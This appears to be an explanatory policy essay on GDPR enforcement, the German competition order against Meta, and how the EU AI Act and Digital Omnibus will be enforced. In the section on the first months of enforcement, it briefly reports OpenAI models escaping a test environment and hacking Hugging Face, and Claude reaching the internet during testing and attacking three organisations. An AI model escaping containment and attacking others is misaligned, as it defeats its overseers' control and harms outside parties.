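Regulators imposed no fines over websites' use of vendors until December 2020, so concentration rose before any enforcement in that industry. This favours the view that the law itself helped large firms. A website can share legal responsibility for what its vendors do with personal data, so it has a reason to keep well-known vendors and drop obscure ones. When a website dropped either Google's advertising service or a competing one and kept the other, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Users' choices seem to have mattered little, since concentration rose by about the same amount on websites with and without a tool for requesting consent.

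The rise also mostly disappeared within seven months, so by itself it can't explain lasting dominance. Johnson and colleagues could not fully explain why it faded, because the use of vendors had been growing for years and they had no unaffected websites to show what would have happened without the GDPR. They suggest, among other explanations, that websites stopped worrying when no fines came. If that's right, weak enforcement let smaller vendors recover, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect from Ryan's argument.

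Later events support this suggestion. France's data protection authority announced that it would enforce its cookie rules from April 2021, and had already fined Google and Amazon. Around the deadline, websites cut their vendors by 3.6% and the HHI rose from 179 to 190, above its 2018 peak. In autumn 2020, an industry-wide change to the system for recording users' consent had a larger effect. So at least one kind of stricter enforcement appears to have increased concentration, although other changes around the same dates may have contributed.

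But the French authority pressured websites, which responded by dropping small vendors. Ryan wants authorities to act against the way Google and Meta combine data internally. That wouldn't give websites any new reason to avoid small vendors, and it might make Google's services less attractive to advertisers. The French episode therefore shows a risk of enforcing the GDPR against everyone at once, but it is weak evidence of what enforcement against Google and Meta would do.

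Neither study tests Ryan's mechanism, because a website that uses Google Analytics counts as one link to Google whether Google keeps the data separate or merges them with a person's YouTube history. Johnson and colleagues also did not observe prices or vendors' revenue.

The economists also looked for an effect of stricter regulators, using a 2008 survey that asked organisations how strict their national authority was. Websites with users mainly in stricter countries dropped slightly fewer vendors at first and added fewer back later, but neither difference was statistically significant once the economists accounted for other characteristics. They found that websites used fewer vendors when more people were searching for information about the GDPR, and that this relationship was weaker under strict regulators. They speculated that lax authorities respond more to public attention, and called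 their measures "flawed proxies". A survey about the regulators of ordinary websites, taken ten years before the GDPR took effect, can't show whether Ireland's treatment of Google affected Google's market share.

### The German order against Meta

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, came closer to testing limits on data pooling. In February 2019 it prohibited Facebook from combining data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites with users' Facebook accounts unless the users freely consented. Facebook could not make that consent a condition of using the network. PYMNTS reported that the authority's president, Andreas Mundt, called this an "internal divestiture of Facebook's data".

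The authority's reasoning was close to Ryan's. According to the legal commentary *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it found that Facebook had more than 95% of daily users in the German market for private social networks. It argued that pooled data let Facebook charge more for advertising and made it harder for new networks to enter. Collecting better data normally counts as fair competition, but Facebook had collected its data unlawfully, which gave it an advantage over competitors that obeyed the GDPR. This is the clearest official support for the idea that breaking privacy law can strengthen a dominant firm. However, the argument concerns likely effects, and the authority also attributed Facebook's dominance to network effects and the difficulty of switching.

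Facebook appealed, and the order spent years in the courts. On 4 July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may treat a GDPR breach as a "vital clue" that a dominant firm has abused its position, if it consults the data protection authorities. According to the commentary, the court also found that only consent could legally justify Facebook's use of the data. The judges called access to personal data an important part of competition between digital companies, but they were answering legal questions from a German court and did not measure how much Facebook had gained.

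Meta introduced an accounts centre in 2023 that lets people choose whether to link Facebook and Instagram. It also added a setting to keep data from outside websites and apps separate from their Facebook data. Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024) called the full set of measures sufficient to close the case but stressed that some competition concerns remained. Meta withdrew its appeal more than five years after the original order. So the German competition authority, which operates outside the one-stop shop, took about as long to change Meta's conduct as the DPC took to decide noyb's complaint.

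The authority's announcement describes the new settings in detail but does not give figures on how many people chose to keep their data separate or report any change in Meta's market share or advertising prices. Even a measured change would be hard to interpret because there is no longer an obvious comparison group. Since March 2024, the DMA has required Meta to obtain consent before combining data across its main services anywhere in the EU, so users in Germany and elsewhere in the EU now have similar protection.

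## What the argument implies for enforcing the EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, six years after the GDPR began to apply, and did not give it a one-stop shop. The European Commission supervises the companies that build general-purpose AI models, wherever in Europe they have their offices. This arrangement should work better if Ireland was the main reason the GDPR failed to restrain big tech. But if the authorities were reluctant to confront large American companies, the Commission may be just as reluctant.

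### Who enforces what

The Act has two main sets of rules. One covers AI systems, such as a bank's credit-scoring tool, and becomes stricter as the risk rises. The other covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. Providers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and assess their risks, for example to public security.

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls the Act's enforcement system a hybrid. The Commission, through its AI Office, has sole authority over general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities check most AI systems. Researchers Marcelin cites think the national part is still dominant and could lead to uneven enforcement.

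The Digital Omnibus has since moved oversight of some AI systems to Brussels. The part of the Commission's package on AI became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), while the part that would amend the GDPR is still under negotiation. Since 2 August, the AI Office has been responsible for AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same provider, such as a chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model, and for AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists the exceptions, which include AI systems used by police, border guards, courts and financial institutions.

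The table compares the one-stop shop with the AI Act, using the Act's 2024 text for complaints, objections and national fines.

| | GDPR one-stop shop | General-purpose AI models | AI systems under national authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may open a case | The lead authority | The Commission | The authority of any country where the system is in use |
| Can one country hold it up? | Yes, until it sends a draft decision | No | Only on its own territory |
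| What a complainant can demand | A decision, with a right to sue an inactive authority | Very little, unless it is a company that builds on the model | That the authority take the complaint into account |
| Deadlines | 12 to 15 months for most investigations, from April 2027 | None for finishing an investigation | Three months for other countries to object to a restriction |
| Who collects fines | The lead authority, in Ireland only after a court confirms them | The Commission | The authority or a court, as each country decides |

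For general-purpose models, there is no lead country and no draft to wait for. National authorities don't have to wait for each other either. If Spain's authority finds that an AI system is dangerous, it can restrict the system in Spain even if the provider is based in Dublin. If neither the Commission nor another authority objects within three months, the other countries have to restrict it too. If someone objects, the Commission decides.

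Commission fines should also be easier to collect, because no national court has to confirm them and a company that appeals to the EU courts normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. This would avoid much of the delay that has left almost all of the DPC's fines unpaid.

Complainants are worse off under the AI Act than under the GDPR. noyb's whole method depends on the GDPR's right to complain and to sue an authority that does nothing. *The Enforcement Dilemmas in Europe's Digital Rulebook* (De Gregorio and Demková, 2025) points out that the AI Act gives private parties fewer remedies. De Gregorio and Demková also blame the GDPR's one-stop shop for delays and forum shopping, where companies choose the country with the most convenient regulator. Schrems had to sue the DPC repeatedly to get a decision under the GDPR, but he would find it much harder to force the AI Office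 to act.

The Act also does little to make the Commission act quickly. Article 75c, which the omnibus added, provides for limitation periods and requires the AI Office to issue a formal decision when it closes a case without finding a breach. A limitation period can stop a regulator from acting too late without making it start early.

It is too soon to judge the national authorities. Member states had to name a contact point by August 2025, but by March 2026 the Commission's list had only eight of 27, according to Marcelin. The omnibus also postponed many rules on high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Commission's stated reason was that the technical standards weren't ready.

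### Ryan's warning about the Commission

Ryan blamed the Commission as well as Ireland. In his 2022 speech to competition regulators, he said it had failed to check whether countries applied the GDPR and failed to intervene when they didn't. He welcomed the Digital Markets Act because the Commission could use it, without waiting for the DPC, to stop the largest platforms from combining data. He called this "potentially profound". But he said there would be no point in having the new law if the next Commission treated it the same way as the GDPR.

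His warning was about the Digital Markets Act, but it applies at least as strongly to general-purpose AI models. National authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over these models but can't use those powers themselves. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, told members of the European Parliament that the EDPB has no role in enforcing the AI Act either (Wiewiórowski (2026), in *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). If the AI Office made a mistake in a company's favour, as the DPC did over Meta's advertising, no other regulator could correct it.

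By November 2025, Ryan had extended his complaint to AI. He and Riekeles wrote that Europe's problem with AI rules is that it "hypes those rules and then neglects to enforce them", not that it has too many. They accused the Commission of delaying or not applying its laws on technology giants for fear of offending Donald Trump. Such political pressure is arguably a greater risk for the AI Act than for the GDPR, because the AI Office, unlike the independent DPC, is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with Washington.

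MacCarthy and Propp (2025), in *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation*, argue that the Commission did not give in to Trump. Within about three weeks of proposing the omnibus, the Commission fined X €120 million and opened investigations involving Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google. They conclude that the omnibus was mainly a response to European fears of falling behind in AI. Given these examples, a general policy of sparing American companies is unlikely. But only the fine on X was a final decision, and the DPC's long inquiry into Google's location tracking shows that opening a case is much easier than finishing one.

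Ryan could also be right that the Commission holds back but wrong about the main reason. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises New York Times reporting that shortages of staff and money, along with fears about competitiveness, slowed the Act's implementation. The reporting also found that the Commission's leaders were undecided about further regulation because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

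### The first months of enforcement

Two incidents in summer 2026 gave the Commission its first test. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the office's first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

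On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

If the Commission keeps to that schedule, it will open formal cases about half a year after OpenAI's disclosure. The DPC took more than 14 months to open its Google inquiry, partly because the authorities first had to confirm which of them would lead. The Commission has been quicker so far, and it chose two prominent American companies for its first cases. This is some evidence that it isn't too afraid of Washington to act, although it hasn't yet imposed anything on either company.

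Even with political will, the investigations may fail because the AI Act may not cover the incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment, but several lawyers doubt this. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore spend years arguing in court about whether the Act applies. The DPC has defended its own slowness on similar grounds.

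Staffing is another concern. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk reports that even Axel Voss, an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

The DPC's deputy commissioner Cian O'Brien said in June 2026 that guidance, cooperation between regulators and judgments from the Court of Justice would be key to applying the AI Act consistently across countries (Figueiredo (2026), in *AI Act alignment will require lessons learned from GDPR, Irish regulator says*). He had been asked about consistency, and his advice on that is sensible, but regulators that wait for judgments before acting will be very slow, as the WhatsApp litigation showed.

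### Who may train AI on personal data

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so data protection authorities still decide whether a company may use personal data to train a model. If someone complains that Meta unlawfully trained its AI on their posts, the DPC still leads the case. So the Commission's new powers don't remove the Irish bottleneck for the AI question Ryan and Schrems care most about.

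Many AI developers already rely on "legitimate interests" rather than consent as their legal ground for training, but lawyers dispute whether they may. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the pending part of the omnibus would settle this by stating in the GDPR that companies may develop and operate AI on that ground.

Riekeles and Ryan objected that the change would let Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft "legitimise years of ill-gotten data gains" and make it impossible for European competitors to catch up. They would prefer authorities to remove this illegal advantage by enforcing existing law. They also pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that strict rules don't prevent innovation. However, the rules they cited apply before a company releases a model, which is a different burden from limits on training data.

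The proposal seemed dead in April 2026, when the member states rejected it in a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Ireland revived it after taking over the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. In *AI* (2026), a September statement on a leaked Irish draft, noyb called the plan a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group said that companies could use decades-old chats and posts, and even data about people who had never been their customers, without asking anyone. It also noted that most American and Chinese AI companies have their EU headquarters in Ireland.

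The Council approved a version of the text on 21 October. noyb's response, also titled *AI* (2026), dismissed the text's safeguards, such as a right to object in specific cases, because the GDPR already provides them. Schrems said that the change "primarily benefits the big players", which have already collected huge amounts of data. As in his earlier remarks on the omnibus, he was criticising a change in the law, not a failure to enforce it.

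noyb wrote that the text had Germany's support. In fact Germany voted against the Council's overall position, together with Austria and Estonia, partly because it wanted an impact assessment first, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany may still have favoured the article on AI, since noyb had earlier published German proposals to loosen the rules.

noyb's claim that AI training would become "automatically" lawful is also open to dispute. noyb reads the new article as deciding in advance that a company's interests outweigh people's rights. If courts instead required companies to keep weighing the two, a data protection authority could still rule against Meta. Purpose limitation is a separate requirement, so a valid legal ground for training wouldn't by itself let Google reuse everything it has ever collected. But the Commission's proposal would also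 weaken that principle. MacCarthy and Propp report that it would treat scientific research, including commercial research, as compatible with whatever purpose the data were first collected for.

The economic half of the objection is less certain. Google and Meta would gain a clearer right to use data that no start-up can match, but such data can't be essential for building a leading model, because OpenAI and Anthropic became leading AI developers without decades of search or social media records. The data may matter more for personalised assistants and advertising, where knowing the individual user is valuable.

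### The case for looser data rules

Irish minister Thomas Byrne said the Council's changes would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as quoted by White in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Legal certainty is the better argument for the AI article. Authorities have accepted that developing AI can be a legitimate interest, but companies still find that legal basis hard to rely on in practice, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*.

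Barczentewicz, in *The EDPB’s AI Opinion Shows the Need for GDPR Enforcement Reform*, criticizes the EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models for giving developers a long list of things to try and no assurance that any of them would be enough. He thinks a founder who can choose where to start an AI company would have good reason to avoid the EU. He considers the GDPR's text flexible enough and blames data protection authorities for putting privacy above everything else. He suggests giving the power to fine to politically accountable officials, or to authorities that must also consider growth and innovation.

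Barczentewicz agrees with Ryan and Schrems that enforcement is a bigger problem than the text, but he thinks enforcement is too strict, while they think it is too weak. Both complaints can be true. While a regulator spends four years deciding whether a practice is lawful, Meta can continue it and pay lawyers to defend it. A start-up considering the same practice can't find out whether it is allowed, and one large fine could ruin the company. Faster decisions would help with both problems. Looser rules might reassure the start-up, but they would also permit more of what Meta already does.

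Some critics on each side therefore doubt that rewriting the law will achieve much. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) warned that changes to the text would disappoint unless enforcement changed too. De Gregorio and Demková, who want to keep strong protections, argue that simplification should improve enforcement without changing the substance of the rules. MacCarthy and Propp suspect that Europe's fragmented market, shallow capital markets and harsh bankruptcy laws hold its technology companies back more than digital rules do. If they are right, neither looser data rules nor full enforcement would be enough to produce a European rival to Google.

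None of the GDPR changes is law yet. The European Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027 and can negotiate with the Council only after that. Stroebele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October.
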